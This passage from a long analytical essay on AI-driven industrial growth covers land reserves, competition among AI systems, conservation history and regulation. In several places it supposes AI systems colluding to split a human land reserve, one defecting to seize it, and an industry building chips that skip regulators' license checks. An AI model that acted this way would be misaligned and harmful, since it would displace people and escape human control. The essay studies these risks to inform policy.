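Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which each system multiplies, and bars mark averages. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in the trait as systems copy themselves. Suppose half of all AI systems spare farmland (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). Over 20 months, the systems that spare farmland double in number and the others quadruple. The average *w* is 3 and the covariance is −0.5, so the share that spares farmland changes by −0.5/3, or −1/6, from one-half to one-third.

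Binder reasons similarly about governments. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, and even if both gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from using them. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This is a good argument that a ban on automated industry would be hard to maintain, but it is weaker when applied to farmland, because a government can allow robots and still keep them off farmland, which would slow growth much less than a ban.

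### Giving up a percentage or a fixed amount

Competing AI systems lose much more from some kinds of generosity than from others. The table compares two groups of AI systems that start at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles every 10 months, which is close to Binder's estimate. The other follows one of three policies, and the table shows how its share of the total changes under each.

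| What the second group does | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives people half of its output, always | 50% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Gives people a fixed amount each year, a tenth of its initial yearly output | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| Gives people nothing until growth ends | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the second group doubles every 20 months. If two groups double every *T*₁ and *T*₂ months, the size of the slower one relative to the faster one changes by a factor of

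2^(−*t*(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂))

after *t* months. With doubling times of 10 and 20 months, the slower group's relative size halves every 20 months.

The second row is very different. If a group's output grows at rate λ when it reinvests everything, and it gives people a fixed amount *s* each year, its output is

*Y*(*t*) = *s* + (*Y*₀ − *s*)e^(λ*t*).

However long growth lasts, this group stays at least 1 − *s*/*Y*₀ times as large as a rival that started at the same size and gave nothing. People need roughly fixed amounts of food, land and energy, so supplying them would put a large system at little competitive disadvantage. Supplying them would be much harder early on. Making bacterial food for everyone would take more electricity than the world now generates, but less than a thousandth of the 6,000 terawatts that Binder's solar panels could produce if they covered all land.

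The third group loses nothing, because its plans for later don't affect its growth now. Its goals might drift as it copies itself, but software can compare itself with backup copies, so drift is easier to prevent than mutation in animals. Waiting is a good strategy for a system that wants to restore forests or build cities someday, but it doesn't help people who lose their food in the third year of the expansion.

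On Earth, growth would also stop sooner than the table implies. If the two groups in the first row started with equal halves of today's 18 terawatts, together they would reach 6,000 terawatts in less than eight years. The slower group would then have about 4 percent, or nearly 230 terawatts, almost 13 times what the whole world uses now. It could still support everyone it cared about if it kept its land. A shrinking share becomes dangerous when faster-growing rivals can seize that land or outbid people for the land they rent.

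Selection also takes time to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, which gives selection a lot of influence. On Earth, going from today's energy use to 6,000 terawatts takes only about 8.4 doublings. Over that span, a group that grew 1 percent more slowly than a rival that started at the same size would end up 94 percent as large. It would take about a thousand doublings for the slower group to fall to a thousandth of its rival's size.

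AI designs could change much faster than factories, though. Hendrycks points out that many generations of software could pass in minutes. A company could switch overnight from software that spares farmland to software that doesn't, without waiting for a rival's factories to outgrow its own. That makes selection among designs the more serious danger. But selection would favor software that respected farmland if customers, courts or other AI systems made building on farmland unprofitable, so the outcome depends heavily on who sets the rules and whether they can enforce them.

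### What a land reserve would take from industry

Suppose industry could use every piece of land except a fraction *f* that people keep. Its maximum size falls to 1 − *f* of what it would have been, so it loses

log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) doublings.

If industry then grew in space at the same speed, it would remain behind by a fixed delay, equal to the time those doublings take. The table shows that delay for two of the solar-powered economies described earlier, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half.

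| Land people keep | Share of land | Doublings lost | Delay if industry doubles every 1.4 years | Delay if it doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for bacterial food and a modest energy supply | 0.6% | 0.008 | 4 days | 9 days |
| Today's cropland | 12% | 0.18 | 3 months | 7 months |
| One-third of all land | 33% | 0.58 | 10 months | 21 months |
| Today's cropland and pasture | 37% | 0.67 | 11 months | 2 years |
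| Nine-tenths of all land | 90% | 3.3 | 4.7 years | 10 years |

People could therefore keep all their farms, and AI expansion would be smaller by less than one doubling. This wouldn't protect the climate, because covering the other two-thirds of the land with dark panels would warm the planet by about 4 K. Protecting the climate would require a much larger reserve or much paler panels.

Operators could promise to leave a third of the land alone and keep that promise for years while giving up almost nothing, except where farmland had the best sites. Most of the sacrifice would come after the other land was full, and nobody would know how firm the promise was until then. If the land covered by industry doubled every 1.4 years, industry would expand from two-thirds of the land to all of it in the last ten months.

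If every rival accepted the same reserve, each would end up a third smaller than it could have been, but none would fall behind another. Rivals that expanded mainly to keep up could easily accept this. A system with an unlimited goal, such as MIRI's imagined car painter, would still seek the missing third.

The position changes if one rival breaks the agreement. Suppose ten equal systems have filled two-thirds of the land, so each holds 6.7 percent. If one takes the whole reserve while the others wait, it holds 40 percent, six times as much as any other system. The others would anticipate this, and each might move into the reserve first.

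### Rivals that watch one another

Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, in which cooperating AI systems band together to restrain any that try to dominate. He compares it to human groups that unite against a would-be tyrant, but notes that it works only while no member is stronger than the rest combined, and that power often becomes highly concentrated.

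The reserve must therefore be small enough that taking it doesn't make one system stronger than all the others. With *n* equal rivals, a system that takes the whole reserve holds *f* + (1 − *f*)/*n* of the land. That is less than half as long as

*f* < (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)).

With ten rivals, the reserve can be as large as 44 percent of the land before a cheater gains the upper hand. With three, the limit is 25 percent, and with two, any reserve gives the cheater the upper hand. So a few giant AI companies might have more trouble protecting people's farms than many smaller ones would. Land is only a rough measure of strength, but most of a solar-powered industry's energy would come from it.

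A cheater would also need time to take land. If its industry doubled every 1.4 years, a cheater among ten rivals would need about three and a half years to grow from 6.7 to 40 percent. Satellites would show the new panels almost at once, and the others could stop selling the cheater chips and spare parts. If industry doubled every ten days, they would have less than four weeks to do this.

This differs greatly from Hanson's frontier, where seeds travel so fast that property rights are hard to enforce. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson himself makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That coordination might not require a world government. Bostrom suggests in *What is a Singleton?* that a moral code could achieve it too, if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. For example, AI systems could trade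 on good terms only with those that respected the reserve.

But a balance of power can just as easily work against people. The ten rivals could agree to divide the reserve equally, so that each held 10 percent of the land instead of 6.7. Each would grow by half, and none would gain on the others. If no system cared about people, all of them would prefer this agreement, and they could enforce it with the same satellites and boycotts.

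One sympathetic system among the ten could keep people alive without persuading the others. Bacterial food and a modest energy supply would take 0.6 percent of all the land, or 6 percent of the system's one-tenth share. The system couldn't preserve the farms with its share alone, because they cover a third of the land, more than three times what it would own. It would need allies or something valuable to trade.

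### Battleships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty is an example of rivals limiting their own growth. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to keep their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so no country could get far ahead before the others noticed. Navies competed in large cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number.

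The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japan resented its smaller share and had given the required two years' notice of withdrawal in 1934. Britain, the United States and Japan all began new battleships in 1937. So rivals without a common government restrained themselves for well over a decade, and then one departure was enough to restart the race. Two years' notice was reasonable when a battleship took about four years to build, but it would be far too long if industry doubled every year, since a country could quadruple its factories in that time.

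Enforcement would also have to cover small holdouts because, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, even a tiny initial investment is enough to double the economy in about twelve years.

The treaty is poor evidence, though, that rivals would protect bystanders. Each government saved money and reduced a threat to its own fleet, whereas rivals who reserved farmland for people would be giving something up for someone else's benefit.

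### What could settle the disagreement

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI systems can share a resource by having groups of language-model agents fish from a simulated lake whose stock recovered only if they left enough fish. Most models emptied the lake, and even the best kept the fishery going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to one another. Newer models may do much better, but the test covered only agents that themselves needed the fish.

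A more relevant experiment would add a village that also needed the fish and could not reward or punish the agents. Some agents would start with instructions to leave fish for the village, and after each round researchers would copy all the agents in proportion to their catch. If the agents with those instructions disappeared even when the village needed very little, the case for selection would be much stronger. If they survived, or if the agents punished those that took the village's share, competition would look less decisive. Repeating the experiment with three agents and then with ten would test whether larger groups are better at restraining a cheater.

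The best evidence from the real economy would be what happens to automated companies that don't reinvest everything. Many large companies have paid out much of their profit for decades and kept their customers, so competition today allows aims other than expansion. If automated companies that reinvested half of their output fell from half of the market to a tenth within five years, selection for expansion would be about as strong as the first row of the earlier table implies. If their share held steady, owners could leave land alone while industry was still growing without being outcompeted.

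## What saved wild species, and whether it would work for people

Wild animals have long lived alongside people, a competitor that keeps expanding. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, argues that a superintelligent AI system could push people to the margins in its search for materials and energy, as people have done to other species. But people have spared some species, occasionally at real expense. Their reasons are some of the best available evidence on what protects a weak party from a stronger one that isn't hostile to it.

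### What human expansion took

In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported that the extent and condition of natural ecosystems had fallen by 47 percent on average from their estimated natural state. Jaureguiberry and colleagues later confirmed, in the ranking described at the start, that changes in land and sea use were the main cause of recent losses. By April 2024 scientists had listed more than 44,000 species as at risk of extinction, according to the University of Oxford's *First-of-its-kind study definitively shows that conservation actions are effective* (2024).

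About 100,000 years ago, the world's land mammals weighed around 120 million tons, and nearly all of them were wild. The weight of wild mammals has since dropped by roughly 85 percent, according to Our World in Data, but the total weight of mammals has grown greatly. People and their livestock now make up about 95 percent of that total. People alone weigh six times as much as all wild mammals, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*.

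Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals are rough. Critics of the estimate used local population densities to calculate that 158 species alone weigh 55 million tons. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that this method gives implausibly large populations and puts about 85 percent of the weight in only ten species. Even the critics' figure is less than a tenth of the weight of the world's livestock. So the land can still feed a great many mammals, but people have given most of it to the ones they want. Some of the most successful wild mammals, such as white-tailed deer and wild boar, do well around farms and benefited when people removed wolves.

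### How often conservation works

*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) combined 665 comparisons from 186 studies of what happened under a conservation measure and what happened, or would have happened, without it. In 45 percent of the comparisons, nature improved or held steady and did better than it would have without action. In another 21 percent it declined, but more slowly. In about a third it did worse with the measure than without it. For example, workers in India who pulled out an invasive seaweed helped it spread. Half of the studies came from western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, so the average may be too hopeful for countries with less money for enforcement.

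Of the four conservation methods with enough data to judge, removing invasive species had the largest measured effect and protected areas had the smallest. The ranking is loose because the studies measured different things, but it makes sense, since killing rats on an island deprives people of almost nothing, while a park takes land that somebody could have farmed or logged.

Prevented extinctions are harder to count because nobody can observe them. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, asked 28 bird evaluators and 26 mammal evaluators to estimate how likely each of 60 species would have been to die out if conservation had stopped in 1993. Conservation prevented 28 extinctions by 2020 if we count only species with a probability of at least 90 percent and those that survived only in captivity, or 48 if we count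 every species above 50 percent. Fifteen species did die out, or probably did, so without conservation the number would have been about three to four times as high. These estimates call for caution because the evaluators were conservation specialists judging their own field's work. But *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls the estimate almost certainly too low, since it omits species that conservation helped before they became so rare.

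Conservation has still mostly slowed the losses. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* analyzes 928 changes in the status of land vertebrates between 1980 and 2008. Only 68 were improvements, and conservation caused all but four of those.

*Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on what kind of help matters. It covers every bird and mammal species known to have fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950, of which 141 had outcomes that could be judged.

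| What people did | Species | Recovered to at least 100 | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action, such as killing predators, restoring habitat or breeding in captivity | 51 | 61% | 12% |
| Only laws, park designations or campaigns, or nothing | 90 | 2% | 37% |

Laws and designations had no measurable link with recovery unless people also did physical conservation work. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

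The United States' Endangered Species Act lets citizens take violators to court, and agencies write recovery plans under it. A law like that leads to physical work more often than a park that exists only on a map does. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019) estimate that the act has prevented about 291 extinctions. They work for an advocacy group that often sues under the act, and their estimate relies on assumptions about how fast unprotected species die out.

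### Parks compared with similar land

Mammals at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest in Brazil, now weigh 77 percent less than they once did, and the sites with the most left are in protected areas, according to *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga*. Protection may not be why those sites have more left, because governments tend to put parks on steep, remote land that farmers don't want, where animals might have survived anyway.

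Much of the apparent success of parks comes from their being in places that few people wanted. To correct for this, researchers match each piece of protected land with unprotected land of similar slope, soil and distance from roads. Suppose a park loses 2 percent of its forest while unprotected land overall loses 12 percent, but similar unprotected land loses only 5 percent. The park has saved 3 percent of its forest, not 10. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff made this comparison for 147 countries in 2011. Protection reduced clearing in three-quarters of them, but matching cut the estimated benefit by at least half in about 80 percent of countries. In 2019 Jonas Geldmann and colleagues compared more than 12,000 protected areas with matched land and found that, on average, protection had not slowed the growth of human pressure.

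### Whales, gorillas and wolves

Whalers killed nearly three million great whales in the twentieth century. Milo (2025) estimates that industrial fishing and whaling have halved the movement of marine animals (their weight times the distance they travel) since 1850.

The worst killing of whales came after kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps, a change often credited with saving them. By then chemists had learned to turn whale oil into margarine and soap. By the 1960s vegetable oils were cheap and whales were so scarce that fleets were losing money. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling, and most of the countries in favor had no whaling industry left. Earlier limits had failed partly because Soviet fleets hid catches of around 180,000 whales. Humpbacks off Brazil have since recovered from a few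 hundred to about 25,000, close to their original number, while Antarctic blue whales remain far below theirs.

The mathematician Colin Clark explained in 1973 why even a sole owner of the whales might have wiped them out. If a whale population grows by 5 percent a year, its owner can take 5 percent of its value each year forever. If money invested elsewhere earns 10 percent, the owner makes more by killing all the whales and investing the proceeds, unless the last ones are too expensive to find. In Binder's automated economy, where investment could grow by 60 percent a year, hardly any living thing would be worth keeping for the income it produces.

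Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest covering about 800 square kilometers in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The larger of the two populations fell to around 250 in the early 1980s, but together they now exceed 1,000. Rangers remove snares, and vets treat injured gorillas in the wild. Martha Robbins and colleagues found in 2011 that groups with daily human attention had grown by about 4 percent a year, while the others had shrunk slightly.

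Tourists pay for much of this. Rwanda sold about $19 million of gorilla permits in 2018, or roughly $1,200 for each hectare of its park. That is three times the rent on American cropland, but far below the $9,600 a hectare that solar companies could offer in the earlier example. Rwanda has given up parkland for money before. Around 1969, before gorilla tourism brought in much, it turned over about two-fifths of the park to growing pyrethrum, a flower used in insecticide.

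Wolves and bears recovered across large areas of Europe without relying on paying visitors. Guillaume Chapron and colleagues counted about 12,000 wolves and 17,000 bears in 2014, mostly outside parks, and Europe had more than 21,000 wolves by 2022. A 1979 international convention and a 1992 European Union directive restricted hunting. Farmers had also been leaving poor hill land for decades, so forests and deer had returned. Laws were enough partly because some wolves had survived and could spread on their own once people stopped shooting them. City voters supported the wolves, and governments compensated farmers for dead sheep. In 2025 the European Union weakened the wolf's protection after farmers complained.

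### A porpoise that nobody wanted to kill

The vaquita, a small porpoise in Mexico's Gulf of California, drowns in nets that fishers set for shrimp and totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder smugglers sell in China. The fishers gain nothing from catching vaquitas, so this is close to displacement without hostility. The population has fallen from nearly 600 in 1997 to about 10 now.

Mexico created a refuge for the vaquita, banned the nets that were killing it and paid fishers to stay ashore. But illegal fishing paid better, and the authorities didn't stop it. Many people cared about the vaquita, but they had no control over the fishing. Inbreeding isn't to blame, because researchers have found no substantial harm from it. Smith and colleagues count the vaquita among the species that received direct action, so even direct action can fail if the cause of death continues.

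Delay can also lead to extinction. Conservationists knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, was disappearing, but it died out while officials were still deciding what to do.

### The same conditions for people

The mountain gorillas' forest covers about six millionths of the world's ice-free land, whereas people farm 37 percent of that land. Each gorilla has about 75 hectares, compared with 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, but there are nearly eight million people for every mountain gorilla. Even if everyone lived on bacterial food and a modest energy supply, people would need about a thousand times the gorillas' range. People are therefore much harder to spare than gorillas as long as industry is confined to the Earth.

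Conservation spending is also a rare measure of what weak concern achieves. Langhammer and colleagues put it at more than $121 billion a year, about a thousandth of the world's income. That share is a billion times the trillionth that Christiano used as his example of trivial generosity, yet species keep disappearing because leaving them enough room would take much more than a thousandth. An AI-run economy that cared about people as much as people care about wildlife might likewise leave people too little room until it could use the rest of the solar system.

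The species that recovered also had powerful sympathizers. Gorillas couldn't create that sympathy, but people design AI systems and can try to make them care. People can also vote, sue and explain what they need. These abilities are the biggest difference in people's favor, though much of this advantage depends on training that works and on courts that AI-run firms still obey. Human sympathy has also been selective, doing far more for whales and gorillas than for freshwater mussels, and nobody knows whether AI systems would treat people more like the gorillas or the mussels.

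Boundaries protected wild species where someone enforced them on the ground. People also have an advantage here, because they already own land, keep records of it and have police, while wild animals such as gorillas depend entirely on human guards. But a title deed is a legal protection, and legal protections without physical enforcement did little for the rarest species. If AI-run firms became stronger than any government, people would need other AI systems to guard their land.

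Of the conditions that saved wild species, earning income seems the least likely to work for people. Gorillas bring in money because tourists will spend $1,500 to see them, and a few gorillas are enough to meet the demand. Eight billion people could not all live on what machines would pay to observe them. People, unlike gorillas, can own property, and they would have to live on that instead.

Early action mattered less for wild species than biologists expected. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds, though it has declined again since the 1990s, and the Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless island bird, went from an estimated 23 birds to 1,638. But those species were rescued by humans, who still controlled the planet. People would have no comparable rescuer after losing control, so they would have to act while they still had political power, regardless of the size of their population.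 Recovery was also slow. Among the species in Smith and colleagues' study that recovered after direct action, half took at least 18 years to reach 100 individuals. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 260,000-fold in that time.

Europe's wolves suggest that a weaker party can also be saved if the stronger one stops needing the land. Farmers could abandon poor hillsides because better land elsewhere fed everyone. Industry might likewise leave the Earth for better sites in space, but only if its demand for land on Earth stopped growing.

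### Whether a reserve would count as success

Conservationists usually judge success by whether a species survives, so they consider about 1,000 gorillas in two forests a triumph. By that standard, a reserve holding a million healthy people would count as saving humanity, even if the other 99.99 percent had died or never been born. An AI system that valued the human species but not particular people might be satisfied with that.

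Life in a reserve also depends on whoever runs it. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (2012) warned that a growing number of species survive only through constant attention and funding. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* found that conservation had prevented extinctions but that relatively few species showed signs of full recovery. If the managers lost interest, many of these species would decline again.

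Parks also show what can happen to people when someone more powerful reserves their land for another purpose. In a 2006 study of several Central African parks, Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau found that removal tended to leave people poorer, with less land and less secure food. Others have gained from parks. In 2019, Robin Naidoo and colleagues found that households in developing countries near parks with tourism were about 17 percent wealthier than similar households farther away. But that survey covered people who still lived nearby, so it can't show what happened to those who had been forced out.

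Protecting the gorillas displaced people. The Batwa had lived by hunting and gathering in the forests of southwestern Uganda. In 1991 the government made these forests national parks and evicted the Batwa, most of whom received no land. Visitors and officials who cared about gorillas had not meant to harm them. A small survey, cited in *The Lancet* in 2006, found that 59 percent of children in landless Batwa families died before the age of five, compared with 18 percent in families that had been given land. The families may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that having somewhere to farm mattered a great deal. In 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that the Batwa were entitled to redress.

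## Rules that could limit the damage

The Batwa won their court ruling 30 years after they lost the forest. A remedy that slow would do little against automated industry that doubled every year. Governments can use lawsuits, taxes, caps and zoning to limit the harm that companies do to bystanders. But they developed these rules for companies that grow by a few percent a year, can't easily leave and belong to people, and any or all of that might not be true of automated industry.

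### Lawsuits and bargains

Liability makes a company pay afterward for the damage it does, which gives it a reason to prevent harm. It works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million and it would refuse to spend $200 million to remove the risk.

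Growth weakens liability further. If a company's wealth doubles every year and a lawsuit takes five years, the share of its wealth that it pays in damages falls to 1/32 of what it would have been at the start. Victims could sue AI systems that owned property, as they sue companies now, but only where a court could seize that property.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that neighbors could settle many such conflicts themselves if bargaining was easy and the law was clear about who held which right. Suppose a factory earns an extra $100,000 a year from a process whose smoke costs 50 farmers $3,000 each, or $150,000 in all. If the farmers have a right to clean air, buying their consent would cost the factory more than the process earns, so the smoke stops. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the farmers can pay it $120,000 to stop. The air ends up clean either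 way, but the farmers are $120,000 poorer if they have to pay for it.

But if each farmer can spare only $1,000, they can't raise enough, and the smoke continues. People who had lost their wages to machines would have the same problem. Bargaining also breaks down when the damage spreads to billions of people, because each person would wait for somebody else to pay. So for displacement, it matters a lot who holds the right at the start. A growing factory might eventually earn enough to buy the farmers out, but if the farmers held the right, it would at least have to pay them.

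### A tax set last year

A tax on damage charges companies for each unit of harm and lets them decide how much to cut. Under a cap, the government sets the total harm allowed and issues permits that add up to it, and companies that can cut cheaply sell their spare permits to others. If the government knew every company's costs, it could get the same result with either policy.

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which is better when the government has to guess. The advantage of a tax over a cap is roughly

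Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²).

*σ*² measures how uncertain the government is about the cost of cutting the damage by one more unit, and *C*″ is how fast that cost rises as companies cut more. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of each further cut changes, and it is negative because the first cuts usually help most. If *σ*² is 4, *C*″ is 1 and *B*″ is −0.5, then Δ is 1 and the tax is better. If *B*″ is −3 instead, Δ is −4 and the cap is better.

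*B*″ is strongly negative near a threshold, where a little more damage causes far more harm. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might attract so few that the rescue fails. Ordering the number needed is safer, even if some flights cost more than necessary.

A limit on waste heat is similar. Suppose governments want to hold the world to Freitas's ceiling of 1,000 terawatts when industry would otherwise release 2,000. They set a tax that makes companies cut their heat by half, then keep the tax fixed while industry doubles every year. The table is based on the assumptions that the fixed tax keeps cutting the heat industry would otherwise release by half, and that each increase in the price of heat produces a proportional further cut.

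| Years later | Heat with no rule, terawatts | With the original tax | With a cap | Permit price, compared with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Same |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.75 times |
| 3 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1.875 times |

The tax allows twice the intended heat after one year and, after three, enough to warm the Earth by nearly 5 K, even without feedbacks. The heat could be greater still if a given tax cuts emissions by a fixed amount, however large they would otherwise have been, as in the model used in *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025). Industry would then release 3,000 terawatts after one year.

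A tax could work as well as the cap if governments raised it by the right amount each year. Weitzman notes that the choice between a tax and a cap hardly matters if planners can adjust their orders continuously and producers respond at once. Legislatures act much more slowly, but they could pass a law that raises the tax automatically whenever measured heat exceeds the target.

Weitzman's formula assumes that the uncertainty is small, so it can't be used to estimate how much better a cap would be for an industry that doubles every year. He also found that taxes do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently. AI-run factories that used the same software and designs would probably have similar costs, which is another reason to prefer a cap.

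*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests letting companies save permits for later if the pollutant accumulates. That suits carbon dioxide, since a ton does much the same damage whether a company emits it this year or next. But saving heat permits would be dangerous, because companies could use several years' worth at once and push the Earth past the limit.

Industry can escape both taxes and caps by moving. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods, so a factory gains less by leaving Europe. The charge works on companies that need European customers, but it would have little effect on automated firms that mostly sold machines to one another.

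### Land set aside in advance

A land reserve is easier to police than a tax because regulators can spot a solar farm in satellite images and don't have to estimate the damage it does. British Columbia created its Agricultural Land Reserve in 1973, when the province was losing thousands of hectares of good farmland a year. The reserve is still close to its original size, at about 4.6 million hectares. But officials have removed fertile land in the south and added poorer land in the north, so a reserve meant to feed people would have to set standards for soil and water as well as area.

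Antarctica makes up almost a tenth of the world's land. In 1991 the countries that govern activity there agreed to ban mining, after spending much of the 1980s negotiating rules to allow it. The ban was fairly easy to accept because nobody was mining there, but for the same reason it has never faced much pressure.

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose a similarly early limit for space. People would use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while the economy is still growing exponentially, since an economy that has used one-eighth is only three doublings from using everything. They calculate that a space economy growing at 3.5 percent a year would take 400 years to reach one-eighth and would then have 60 years to stop growing. If it doubled every year, it would reach one-eighth in about 20 years and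 have three years to stop. They decided against a smaller fraction because small errors in the growth rate make predictions over more doublings unreliable.

The one-eighth limit is meant to keep future industry from running out of materials, and it would need changes to protect people on Earth. One-eighth of the ice-free land is about equal to all of today's cropland, so industry could take all the cropland and still be within the limit.

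### Ozone and carbon

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most successful international limit on an industrial pollutant. It originally gave rich countries until 1998 to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996. Countries have now phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization (cited in Infostart, *Fény az alagút végén*, 2026).

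The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the largest in a decade, though it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Researchers expect the layer to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), about a century after scientists discovered the problem.

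Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of them but earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them, and it could sell substitutes. Jehn (2026) contrasts this with fossil fuel companies, which resist much harder because they would have hardly anything left if they gave up their main product.

The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, to prevent producers from relocating there, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. The OECD adds that the treaty included funding and a procedure for tightening the limits over time. Negotiators disagreed over what to count, and according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, European governments wanted to limit production alone. Europe exported about 40 percent of its output, so it could have met the limits by cutting exports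 while still supplying its own customers. The treaty adopted the rival proposal, which counted production plus imports minus exports.

Some producers violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and emissions fell quickly. The monitoring worked, but a violator that doubled in size every year would have grown 32-fold in those five years.

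The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases in rich countries, had no comparable way to make countries join or comply. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tighter limits wouldn't have helped without enforcement. Trade restrictions might provide that enforcement, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases. A treaty on automated industry might likewise do better with separate rules for reactors, farmland and chips.

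At first, automated industry would resemble the CFC business in one useful way. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips, so a few governments could block sales to a country that broke an agreement. Automated industry would otherwise be more like the oil business, because its growth would require land and energy, which have no substitute. Trade sanctions would also lose their force once automated industry made its own chips and machine tools.

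### What the law covers now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of space and to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing in extraterrestrial matter. The second duty doesn't seem to cover any of the dangers described earlier, because the soot from rockets and the metal from burned-up satellites came from the Earth, and the shade and heat of a solar swarm aren't matter. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) calls the treaty deeply aspirational but weak on enforcement.

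Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. Mondaq notes that victims have seldom used these rules. The best-known case began in 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for 6 million Canadian dollars and got 3 million. It is unclear whether a farmer could claim for a harvest lost to dimmer sunlight, and it would be hard to prove whose satellites were responsible.

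Voluntary limits haven't worked well in orbit. *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (Rayworth, Vida and colleagues, 2026) reports that large satellite networks systematically exceed the brightness limits recommended by the International Astronomical Union. This is unsurprising, because an operator that takes more care pays the whole cost while its competitors share the benefits, as *Space Sustainability* points out about debris.

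The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption and show regulators the record when asked. A separate directive requires larger data centers to report their energy and water use, but neither rule limits consumption.

American states have gone somewhat further. In September 2026 California's governor signed seven laws on data centers, which take effect in January 2027. Data centers of 10 megawatts or more must report their energy use every year, and local permits will require a water supply assessment, according to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills Addressing Energy And Noise Reporting* (2026). The laws are also meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. New Jersey now requires data centers to report their electricity and water use every six months and puts them in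 their own class of electricity customers, according to New Jersey 101.5's *New Jersey data centers now report water and power use* (2026).

These laws could protect neighbors and electricity customers, and the reports would help anyone who later wanted to set a cap. But the laws don't limit the total either. Opponents in California argued that the rules would drive investment to other states, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. If they are right, even modest rules need to cover a wide area to work.

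### A budget for heat

A worldwide cap on heat could also give people an income. If governments divided permits for 1,000 terawatts equally among 8.2 billion people, each person would own permits for about 122 kilowatts. The decent living standard and bacterial food described earlier would together use less than 1 percent of that, and people could sell or rent out the rest.

If the cap counted the extra sunlight that dark panels absorb, it would also limit solar farms to about a tenth of all land. They could still cover most of the world's cropland, so people would need a land reserve as well.

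Someone would also need the power to shut down an operator that ignored the cap. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license. This could give governments that power while they controlled the supply of chips, but an industry that made its own chips could leave out the license check.

### An agreement to grow more slowly

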